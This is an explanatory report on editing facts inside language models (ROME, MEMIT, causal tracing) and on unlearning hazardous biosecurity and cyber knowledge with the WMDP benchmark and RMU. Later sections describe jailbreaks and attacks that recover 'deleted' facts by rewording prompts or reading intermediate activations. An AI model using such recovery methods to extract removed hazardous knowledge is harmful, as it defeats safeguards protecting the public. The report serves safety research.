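# Removing hazardous knowledge from language models: the WMDP benchmark, representation misdirection and their roots in fact editing

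## How language models hold knowledge, and what it means to edit or unlearn it

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it to predict the next word in a very large body of writing, and as its predictions improve, it also becomes able to answer questions about cities, chemistry or computer networks. Researchers have looked for ways to change that knowledge without training a new model from scratch. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, a method that rewrites one fact at a time at the place in the model where the fact seemed to be stored. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead targeted whole areas of biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm. It introduced WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for such knowledge, and RMU, a method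 that scrambles the model's internal state on hazardous text without trying to locate individual facts.

Researchers went from editing single facts in a model to trying to remove its knowledge of a whole field, and they changed their techniques to do so. This report covers what the later work kept from fact editing, what it dropped, and whether the evidence supports those choices. The answers depend largely on how a model turns a prompt into a reply.

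In this report, saying that a model "knows" where the Eiffel Tower is means only that the model puts most of its probability on the right city across different wordings of a prompt about the tower's location.

### From a prompt to an answer

A language model given the unfinished sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-J, the two older models that Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer names are split into several. The name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, for example, becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The model then replaces each token with a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and all later steps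 are arithmetic on these vectors.

The arithmetic runs through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the version of GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues used and 28 in GPT-J. At every layer each token has a current vector, its activation (or hidden state). A layer has two working parts. Attention lets a token draw in information from the tokens before it. The MLP, or feed-forward part, handles each token's vector separately: it multiplies the vector by one large matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Both parts add their output to what is already there. Meng and colleagues write this as a sum, which for a single token comes to

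$$h_{\text{out}} = h_{\text{in}} + a + m$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ is the activation that enters the layer and $h_{\text{out}}$ the one that leaves it, while attention contributes *a* and the MLP contributes *m*. After the last layer the model turns the activation of the final token, here "of", into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. With luck, "Paris" comes out on top.

The numbers in the matrices are the model's weights. This version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion of them, and GPT-J has 6 billion. The weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, but the model computes new activations each time. A lasting change to the model itself therefore requires changing weights, as ROME and RMU both do, even when the goal is to change activations.

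Geva and colleagues describe three steps by which a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". First, the early layers, mostly through their MLPs, add associations with the subject to the activation at "Tower", the subject's last token. To check this, they converted the activation at a subject's last token into its 50 most likely vocabulary items and compared those with words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In the middle and upper layers, close to half of them matched; for "Iron Man", the list included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". These associations can't depend on the question, because attention only draws on earlier tokens and "is in the city of" comes after "Tower". Second, information from those later words, which express the relation, reaches the final token. Third, attention in the upper layers uses the relation to extract the matching attribute,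 the city, from the activation at "Tower".

Geva and colleagues tested this route by blocking parts of it. When they stopped the final token from attending to the subject across a band of middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the predicted answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words, at somewhat earlier layers, cut the probability by 35% to 45%. They observed the extraction step in about 70% of predictions, and studied only prompts that the models already answered correctly. The three steps are therefore a common route to a fact, but probably not the only one.

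The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), which covers work up to the middle of that year, stresses that facts share weights rather than occupying separate units. A change aimed at one fact can therefore disturb unrelated ones.

### Loss, gradient and fine-tuning

Training sets a model's weights, and the same methods can be used later to change them. During training, the model predicts the next token of a real text, and the loss measures how wrong the prediction was. The loss is normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token was "Paris" and the model gave it a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if the model gave it 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

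The gradient measures, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. The training program moves all the weights a small step against the gradient to lower the loss, then repeats this with the next batch of text. Fine-tuning is the same procedure on an already trained model, usually with far less text. Moving the weights up the gradient instead (gradient ascent) makes a text less likely, and this is the most direct way to try to unlearn it.

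### Naming the new answer, or only what must go

Fact editing means changing a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one stated fact. Editors treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in the city of, Paris), and supply a new object. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) moved the tower to Rome in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, using MEMIT, a successor of ROME that spreads the change over several layers. After the edit, the model's top answer was Rome. Patterns of activity associated with Roman antiquity and mythology also appeared, while those associated with the French Revolution and French port cities disappeared. Some of the new activity was at the subject's last token in layers 7 to 10. MEMIT alters those layers, so this activity shows where the edit was made but doesn't prove where the original fact was stored.

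Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, set the two definitions next to each other. Let *f* be the original model, *x* a question and *y* the old answer. For an edit with new answer *y\**, the changed model should satisfy

$$f_{\text{edited}}(x) = \begin{cases} y^* & \text{if } x \text{ is about the target} \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

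and for unlearning

$$f_{\text{unlearned}}(x) \begin{cases} \neq y & \text{if } x \text{ is about the target} \\ = f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The lower lines are identical because both tasks require specificity, meaning that other knowledge stays unchanged. For example, the model should still place the Louvre in Paris. The upper lines differ by one symbol because an edit specifies the new answer, whereas unlearning specifies only the answer to remove, so "Rome", "I don't know" and gibberish all count as "not Paris".

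Leaving the replacement answer open can cause problems. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, asked models about an episode in a singer's life after attempts to unlearn it with various methods. Some of the models produced nonsense and others made up scandals about her. Li, Wang and colleagues propose treating unlearning as a special case of editing, with a suitable refusal as the new answer. This works well for a list of questions, but it is less clear how to write the new answers for a whole branch of virology.

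The phrase "about the target" is also ambiguous. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper on the field's terminology, uses the example of a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France. Should the model also stop stating that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France? The definitions leave this open, so someone has to decide which related facts count as part of the target.

### Forget set and retain set

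In practice, researchers use two collections of text to specify what a model should unlearn and what it should keep. The forget set contains the knowledge the model should lose, and the retain set contains knowledge on which its behaviour should stay the same. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) recommends splitting each set into training and test parts, because a model that fails only on the exact sentences it saw during unlearning has forgotten very little.

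Most methods then combine two objectives, one per set. In the simplest version, which Shankar and colleagues give as the standard trade-off, fine-tuning looks for weights θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta} \; L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \lambda \, L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

so that the loss stays low on the retain set and climbs on the forget set. The number λ sets how hard to push. A large value forgets more and damages more; a small one protects the rest of the model and leaves the forgetting incomplete. According to *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025), methods differ mainly in how they design the forget half. RMU, for instance, replaces it with a target for the model's activations.

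Peleg and colleagues point out that a forget set is finite, while the true retain set is everything else the model knows, which nobody can list. Any actual retain set is therefore a sample. One of their test topics is the Challenger disaster, the loss of an American space shuttle in 1986. To test forgetting, they ask how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart, then ask again without naming it, referring instead to "the disaster of January 1986". To test retention, they ask about the same shuttle's first flight and about the depth of Challenger Deep, an ocean trench that only shares the word. A model can fail by recalling the forgotten fact when the question is reworded, or by losing its knowledge of the trench along with that of the shuttle.

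### A privacy problem first

Unlearning was proposed for privacy before it was applied to knowledge about weapons. In 2014 the European Union's top court affirmed a "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask search engines to drop results about them. By July 2015 Google had received more than a quarter of a million requests, according to Lehigh University's *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations*. In 2015 Cao and Yang's *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* proposed ways for learning systems to drop data on request. Their first reason was privacy, but they also cited security, since an attacker may have planted false training data, and usability.

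The EU then included a right to erasure in Article 17 of its General Data Protection Regulation. According to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), machine-learning researchers commonly read the article as covering trained models as well as stored records, a reading that is still disputed. Under that reading, a company might have to remove the influence of one person's data from a model that also learned from thousands of other people. Retraining the model without that person's data would achieve this, but it is very expensive. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) proposed a cheaper method, which divides the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each, so that a deletion request requires retraining on only one shard.

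By the original, strict standard, unlearning succeeds if the resulting model is indistinguishable from one that never saw the deleted data. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for this. By their definition, WMDP measures the suppression of a capability, since nobody has specified a set of training documents to delete. Under the same definition, RMU counts as obfuscation.

They are right that the guarantee is different. But the strict standard fits hazardous knowledge badly because it concerns particular documents, and a model can acquire a general ability from many documents, none of which would look dangerous alone. Bogen and colleagues give a harmless parallel in which a developer could retrain an image model without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman, and the model might still be able to draw something very like him. Researchers who work on hazardous knowledge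 still use "unlearning" in its looser sense.

### Who can reach the model, and how to test it

Users of a closed model send prompts to the developer's servers and get text back, while the weights stay with the company. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and train them further. This difference matters for unlearning because the developer of a closed model can apply it as the last step before putting the model into service, but can't control what further training people do after an open-weight release. Li, Pan and colleagues stated that their approach did not address someone retraining an open-weight model to restore the knowledge.

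Closed models are vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get answers to dangerous requests that developers have trained the model to refuse. Li, Pan and colleagues start their case for unlearning from this weakness. Training a model to refuse leaves the knowledge in place, whereas a model without the knowledge has nothing useful to give, even when jailbroken.

To find out what a model still knows, researchers mostly use four-choice tests. The best-known is MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge with subjects such as college biology and computer security. The model reads a question and four options, and the tester takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rates most probable. Blind guessing scores 25%. Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023 that Li, Pan and colleagues used, scored 58.1% on MMLU before any unlearning. WMDP has the same format, so the ideal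 outcome is easy to state: about 25% on WMDP, and no change on MMLU. (A score far below 25% would be a bad sign, because a model can only miss the right answer that reliably if something in it still picks the answer out.)

However, a model can score 25% either because it does not express knowledge that is still in its weights (suppression) or because the weights no longer contain that knowledge (removal).

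## The claim that a fact has a location in the model

Fact editing rests on the hope that each fact has a known place in the weights, where an engineer could change or remove it without affecting the rest of the model. The argument for it has three premises: MLP weights store facts as key-value pairs; causal tracing, which corrupts a prompt and then restores the model's activations piece by piece, shows which layers store a given fact; and those layers are the best place to change it. The third premise has held up worst, although researchers at first largely took it for granted because it sounds like common sense.

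### Keys and values in the MLP

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading the MLP's two matrix multiplications as a lookup. Each row of the first matrix is a key $k_i$, and the matching row of the second is a value $v_i$. For an incoming vector *x* and nonlinear function *f*, the layer computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

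A key that matches the input closely adds a lot of its value to the output. A key that doesn't match adds nothing.

Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer and sampled ten keys from each layer. For each sampled key, they collected the 25 passages of training text that activated it most strongly and asked graduate students to look for a pattern. The students found at least one pattern for all 160 keys. A key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to wording, while those in the upper layers mostly responded to topics.

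The values look less like memories. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether its top token matched the next word in the passage that most strongly activated the corresponding key. In the first ten layers it almost never did. In higher layers the rate reached 3.5%, far above chance (0.0004%) but still low. A single memory also seldom determines a layer's prediction. An ordinary input activates between 10% and 50% of a layer's keys, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every one of its values. Some keys also detect patterns that are not facts, such as "ends in 'substitutes'".

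Meng and colleagues therefore used a looser version for ROME. They treat the whole second matrix as the memory, the entire vector that enters it as the key, and the entire vector that comes out as the value. As Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) explain in *KnowledgeDebugger*, a layer then has infinitely many keys instead of a fixed number, and no single neuron has to represent the Eiffel Tower. This is close to a description of matrix multiplication. It becomes a claim about knowledge with the added assumption that, at the last token of a subject's name, the key identifies the subject and the value carries some of the subject's properties. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of these layers, which seems about right.

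### Causal tracing, step by step

Causal tracing runs the same prompt three times. Take "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 completes with "Seattle".

In the clean run, the program records the activation of every token at every layer. In the corrupted run, it adds random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), with a spread three times that of ordinary input vectors. The noise obscures which building the prompt is about, so the probability of "Seattle" drops. The third run starts with the same noise, but at one token and layer the program replaces the corrupted activation with the one from the clean run, then continues the computation. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation carried information needed for the answer. The program repeats this for each token and layer to produce a grid of scores.

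Meng and colleagues define two quantities for a correct answer *o*:

$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports that, for a similar Space Needle prompt in GPT-J, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.4, that activation's indirect effect would be 0.399.

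Averaged over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the total effect was 18.6 percentage points, and restoring one activation, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of them. A second strong site lay at the prompt's final token in the upper layers, as expected, because the model's prediction is computed from that position. Meng and colleagues then restored only the contributions of the MLPs or only those of attention. At the subject's last token, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention 1.6. A single layer contributes too little to register in this version of the test, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once, and a result reported for one layer refers to the band around it.

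In a further check, they restored a clean activation while holding the MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. Activations in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. So the early activations seem to help because MLPs in the middle layers process them.

This average pattern also appears in newer models. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced facts in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and two diffusion models, which fill in masked words using the text on both sides instead of writing from left to right. All four had the same early site, in the early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token. The peaks were weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, and Qwen and its diffusion counterpart also showed some early attention effects.

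Tracing gives much less consistent results for individual facts. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J and found many peaks at layers 1–3 and 16–20, outside layers 4–9, where editing methods usually work. The peaks also shifted with the number of layers restored together. When Benz and colleagues reworded prompts to GPT-2 XL, the traced location changed even though the weights did not. Causal tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's connection with Paris at layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third wording. For the Space Needle, the location moved from layer 18 to layer 14. These few examples were chosen to demonstrate a software tool, so they don't show how often this happens.

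The most likely explanation is that tracing, which swaps activations and leaves the weights unchanged, shows only which activations carry information about the subject towards the answer. Hase and colleagues interpret it this way too. Tracing therefore shows the usual route of recall, averaged over many facts, but not the location of each fact.

### ROME: writing one new pair into a layer

ROME replaces the object of a fact with a new one, *o\**, and keeps the subject *s* and the relation. It changes only the second matrix, *W*, of one MLP layer, which Meng and colleagues chose from the averaged tracing results.

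The program first computes the key *k*. It feeds the model the subject's name after each of 50 short random openings, records the vector that reaches *W* at the name's last token, and averages the 50 vectors. It varies the opening because the vector changes slightly with the text before the name.

With all weights frozen, gradient descent searches for the new value *v\**, an output vector that makes the model answer *o\** when it replaces the MLP's real output at the subject's last token. A second term in the loss keeps the model's predictions for "*s* is a" close to what they were. Without it, an edit that moves a tower to Rome might also make the model stop describing it as a tower. The key identifies only the subject, so the relation and the new object both go into the value.

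The last step is to change *W* so that it maps *k* to *v\** while disturbing the old pairs as little as possible. If the columns of *K* and *V* are the existing keys and values, the problem is

$$\min_{\hat W} \;\lVert \hat W K - V \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k = v^*$$

and it has an exact solution:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v^* - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

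Here $C = KK^\top$ summarizes which keys occur and how they overlap. Nobody has a list of the model's real keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate *C* from Wikipedia text. The numerator of Λ is the difference between the desired output and the layer's current output. The change to *W* is a rank-one matrix, meaning a column times a row, so it pushes the output for every key along the same line. Only the size and sign of the push depend on the key.

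A small case makes this concrete. Let *W* and *C* both be the 2×2 identity matrix, and let *k* = (1,0) and *v\** = (0,2). The layer currently returns (1,0) for this key, so the gap is (0,2) − (1,0) = (−1,2). The denominator is 1. Then

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The edited key now gives (0,2), as it should. The key (0,1), which is at right angles to it, still gives (0,1). But the key (1,1) overlaps with the edited one, and its output moves from (1,1) to (0,3). If that key belonged to another landmark, the edit has damaged what the model stored about that landmark.

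The matrix *C* is there to limit such damage. Suppose the layer's existing keys are exactly (0,1) and (1,1). Then *C* is no longer the identity, and the same formula gives (0.5,2) for the overlapping key, only half as far from the original output. The price is that (0,1) now moves too, to (0.5,0). The total squared error over the two old keys falls by half, but no choice of *W* can satisfy all three keys at once. (Null-space editing, a later approach, restricts the change to directions that existing keys hardly use.)

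A tiny denominator can also cause trouble by making Λ enormous. Benz and colleagues reproduced a failure that others had reported for one-token subjects at the start of a prompt. A single edit placing China in Antarctica raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, fifty-fold. The denominator and the size of the update were both off by three orders of magnitude. Perplexity did not rise this way after an edit with a longer subject (Sri Lanka) or one with a one-token subject in mid-sentence (Germany).

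### Three tests of an edit

Researchers mostly use three tests to judge an edit. The first is whether the model now gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. The second is whether it still gives the new answer when the prompt is paraphrased. The third is whether the edit is specific, meaning that for neighbouring subjects the model still gives the true object a higher probability than the new one.

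Meng and colleagues built a dataset for this, CounterFact, with 21,919 records. Each record specifies a false new object that had a low probability under the model before the edit, because an edit towards an answer that was already fairly likely would be too easy. The neighbouring facts were also chosen to be close to the edited one, because nearly every method looked harmless on an older benchmark that checked randomly chosen unrelated facts.

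These are their results for GPT-2 XL across 7,500 records, with one edit made at a time. Each number is the percentage of tests passed.

| Method | New answer wins | Also when paraphrased | Neighbours keep their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND (a second network predicts the change) | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
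| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Every method but the unedited baseline passes the first test almost perfectly, so the differences show up mainly in the other two columns. Fine-tuning carries the edit over to paraphrases but also changes the answers about neighbouring subjects. Limiting the weight changes protects the neighbours, but the edit then carries over poorly to paraphrases. In one example, the edit was meant to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine. After MEND's edit, the model also put the physicist Robert Millikan in medicine, while ROME left him in astronomy, where the unedited model had wrongly placed him.

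ROME has weaknesses that these scores don't measure. Fifteen volunteers compared text from models edited with ROME and with limited fine-tuning, and found ROME's text more consistent with the new fact but somewhat less fluent. ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is" does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so changing a fact in the everyday sense may take two edits, with two different keys.

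### MEMIT: thousands of edits over several layers

Applying ROME repeatedly soon breaks the model. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) found in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* that ROME did well up to ten edits on GPT-J but deteriorated from 32 onwards. Their alternative, MEMIT, differs from ROME in two ways.

It drops the demand that every new pair fit exactly. MEMIT treats old and new pairs alike as things to fit with the smallest total squared error. With the new keys as columns of $K_1$, and the gaps between wanted and current outputs as columns of *R*, the change to one layer is

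$$\Delta = R K_1^\top \left(C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top\right)^{-1}$$

where $C_0$ stands for the old keys, multiplied by a factor that sets how much they count. In the small case above, with $C_0$ equal to the identity, this moves the output for (1,0) only halfway, to (0.5,1). That compromise costs a little on each edit, and Meng and colleagues suggest it as the reason why ROME still did better on paraphrases when there were only a few edits.

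MEMIT also spreads each edit over a range of layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds the activation at layer 8 that would produce the new answer for each fact. The change to layer 3 covers a sixth of the distance to that target, the change to layer 4 covers a fifth of what is left, and so on until layer 8 covers the remainder. MEMIT recomputes the activations after each change, because changing one layer alters the activations in the layers above it.

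After MEMIT made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases and 88.6% of paraphrases. Neighbouring subjects kept their original answer 73.7% of the time, down from 83.5% before editing. ROME scored about 50% on all three measures, roughly what choosing between the two answers at random would give. MEMIT is a large advance, but the loss among neighbours depends on whether the edits are made together or one after another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that when MEMIT edits were made one after another, the neighbourhood score fell continuously, as it did with ROME, though MEMIT overwrote far fewer of its own earlier edits.

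### Is the traced layer the best layer to edit?

Meng and colleagues had some evidence that the best place to edit a fact is where causal tracing locates it. They applied ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL, and edits generalized best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. That roughly matches the tracing results. But the editing and tracing results were both averages over many facts. If tracing shows where to edit a particular fact, editing layer 17 should work better on a fact that tracing places there than on one it places in layer 5.

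Hase and colleagues tested this on individual facts. They took about a tenth of CounterFact, kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, and traced each one. Then they used ROME to edit each fact at nine layers, from the first to the last, and recorded how much each edit raised the new object's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so facts with a stronger trace there were, if anything, slightly harder to edit. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. In regressions across all the edits, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success. Adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

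Most of the 94.7% of variance explained by the layer must come from the gap between the last layer and all the others, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every other tested layer. Nearly every edit at those layers works, which leaves tracing little to explain. The scores for paraphrases are a fairer test because they vary more. For them, the layer explained 27.9% of the variance and tracing added 2.4 points, too little to be much of a guide for editing. Results were much the same with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers.

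Hase and colleagues considered that replacing a fact might be the wrong task and tried four others, of which fact erasure comes closest to unlearning. Fact erasure lowers the probability of the true answer without specifying a new one. They used the 489 facts to which the model gave at least a 2% probability, so that there was something to erase. With ROME, the choice of layer to edit explained 85.7% of the variance in success, and tracing added nothing measurable. With MEMIT, the layer explained 92.5%, with or without tracing. So knowing where tracing places a fact didn't help to delete it either, at least for single facts. Other researchers have since built localization tests for unlearning itself.

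Tracing helped most on a task designed to resemble it, in which the edit must make the model give the right answer even though noise has been added to the subject of the prompt. Even on this task, tracing added at most 3.2 points.

These experiments used two older models and short factual prompts, but newer results are similar. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) used a refined version of ROME to try every layer for every fact in GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 and Gemma 3, and compared the best layer for each fact with the single layer that did best overall. On CounterFact in Llama 2, the fixed layer scored 0.9995 and the individually chosen layers scored 1.0000. The largest gaps were on a set of biographical texts, for example 0.83 against 0.89 in GPT-2 XL. The best fixed layer differed between models but hardly differed between kinds of fact, which is hard to reconcile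 with the idea that each fact has its own place to be edited.

In their experiments, tracing picked that fixed layer better than random choice did. A method that needs less computation, which compares the gradients for the old and new answers at each layer, usually did better still, although its average advantage on the overall score was only about 2%. Park and Jo likewise found that the best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the traced ones, so they chose layers by trying them out. Some researchers now skip tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, edited models' moral judgments at the default layer in a software library.

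### Why editing works where the fact isn't

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to layer 6 can change a fact that layer 17 might store because the edit overrides the original instead of replacing it. The layers' outputs add up, so a strong enough addition at one layer can outweigh what several others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit that this explanation has a difficulty, since freely swapping a model's layers badly damages it, and so it ought to matter where information enters.

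Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured in the ROME paper that any middle MLP layer could store any fact. If so, successfully editing a fact in a middle layer is weak evidence that the layer stored the fact before the edit.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described one way that intervening on an MLP layer can change a model's answer. The vector inside an MLP is typically four times as long as its output, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on the output. If one prompt is about the Eiffel Tower and another is about the Colosseum, the inner vector has different values for the two prompts along some of the directions that have no effect. Other directions could push the answer towards Rome, but they are dormant because their values are normally about the same for both prompts. An intervention along the sum of one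 direction of each kind uses the difference in the first to activate the second, which changes the answer even though the layer played no part in telling the two landmarks apart.

They found such directions for factual recall, and changing the activation along one of them often made the model give the other landmark's answer. The effect vanished when they removed the silent part. It was also negligible when they swapped the layer's entire inner vector, which should have worked if the layer had stored the fact. They then showed that ROME edits in a wide range of middle layers of GPT-2 XL are approximately equivalent to changing the activation along such a direction. A rank-one edit can therefore succeed by opening a new route through a layer, whether or not that layer stored the fact.

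An example from Benz and colleagues fits this account. They decoded GPT-2 XL's activations layer by layer for the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". In the original model, the first sign of South Africa appeared at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 that changed his birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top candidate at layer 24, so the edited model didn't reach its answer the same way the original had. A single edit is weak evidence, and this one doesn't show whether the weights behind "South Africa" were still intact.

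The premise that links finding a fact to changing it therefore fails. Causal tracing is still evidence about the route by which a model usually recalls a fact. The key-value premise also holds, but in a weaker form than the editing results once seemed to support, because those results show only that an MLP layer can take in a new fact, which doesn't establish that it held the old one. Nearly all of this evidence concerns facts with a subject, a relation and an object. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that editors concentrate on such facts because they are the easiest to work with, which leaves open whether other kinds of learning follow the same pattern.

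## Hazardous knowledge as a target, from one fact to a whole field

To edit a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a researcher specifies a subject, a relation and a new object. The knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon is spread over many papers and textbooks rather than contained in one such fact, and much of it has peaceful uses. In the WMDP paper, Li and colleagues treat knowledge as hazardous if it could help someone develop biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and they rank it in three levels.

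### What counts as hazardous

The lowest level is general science that a model should keep, such as the fact that mitochondria supply cells with energy or that ransomware is a kind of malicious software. The middle level is expert knowledge that someone would need to develop a weapon, such as advanced virology or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The top level is knowledge of the weapons themselves, such as instructions for producing smallpox or attacking a power grid. Publishing a test of that knowledge would help attackers, so Li and colleagues test for and remove the middle level instead. They expect this to remove much of the top level too.

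The direct target is therefore knowledge that honest specialists also use. The middle level includes reverse genetics, a set of methods for reconstructing viruses, which vaccine developers rely on. It also includes research on viral vectors, which are viruses modified to carry genes into cells. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this research is valuable for gene therapy, but argue that wide public access to it would bring little benefit and could do harm. Their argument is plausible for most chatbot users, but not for someone who works in a gene-therapy laboratory.

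Cybersecurity is harder still because, as Li and colleagues concede, most knowledge in the field serves both attack and defence. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses before criminals find them. Some WMDP questions concern common exploitation frameworks, toolkits that both testers and criminals use. Li and colleagues also used "red team", a name for this kind of authorized attacker, as a search term when they collected text for the cybersecurity forget set.

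They see some easier cases in biology, and argue that a model could lose the history of past bioweapons programmes with little harm to work on countermeasures. They therefore expect the biology part of WMDP to be the most useful for unlearning. They also wrote chemistry questions but did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

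So deciding whether to remove a piece of knowledge means considering its level, who needs it and what harm its loss would do. Cooper, Bogen and colleagues, in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, likewise see deciding what to remove as a particular difficulty when unlearning is used for safety.

### Why the form of an edit doesn't fit

The main obstacle to removing a whole field's knowledge through fact editing is writing down the edits, not their number, since MEMIT can make 10,000 at once. Each edit needs a subject, a relation and an object, but expert knowledge includes methods and tacit skills, such as how to find out why an experiment failed, that don't reduce to this form.

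A complete list of dangerous facts would also come close to being a weapons manual, and it could be leaked or stolen. *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, one of the organizations behind WMDP, gives this risk as the reason for removing whole topics. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model can combine harmless pieces of knowledge into a harmful capability. If so, the list would have to include facts that nobody considers dangerous.

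The editor also has to supply a new answer to replace the old one. A false answer to a laboratory question could mislead an honest user, perhaps dangerously. A refusal is safer, but the editor still has to know which questions the model should refuse.

Finally, the people doing the removal have only a sample of the relevant text. Li and colleagues do not train on the WMDP questions because they want a method that can generalize from limited samples to a whole body of hazardous knowledge. A fact editor tries to change what a model says about the Eiffel Tower without changing what it says about the Louvre, whereas hazard unlearning has to extend beyond the papers in the forget set to related hazardous knowledge, while preserving general biology. Li and colleagues cite evidence that earlier unlearning methods struggle without all the relevant training data.

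### Deleting a fact, a fictional world and a behaviour

Three papers from the autumn of 2023 moved from editing towards this larger target. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2023) stayed closest to fact editing. It used ROME and MEMIT to delete one fact at a time and then tried to recover it. The paper already considered weapons as well as privacy, and described as troubling the possibility that a model might be able to explain how to make a bioweapon and merely decline.

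In their main test, they took 587 facts that GPT-J answered correctly, each with a one-token answer, and used ROME to make the model output "dummy" instead. They counted a fact as recovered if the true answer appeared among 20 candidates, since an attacker may be able to try several answers, as with a password. Reading the model's intermediate activations recovered 38% of the deleted facts. Rewording the prompt, which needs no access to the weights, recovered 29%. With a single guess, the best method still succeeded 18% of the time.

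Patil and colleagues then changed the edit's objective to also remove signs of the answer from the intermediate layers. This cut recovery from the activations to about 2%, but rewording the prompt still recovered the answer 28% of the time. Adding reworded prompts to the edit helped only when the edit was so aggressive that the model lost much of its knowledge of neighbouring facts. If one-token answers are this hard to delete, deleting a whole field fact by fact looks unpromising.

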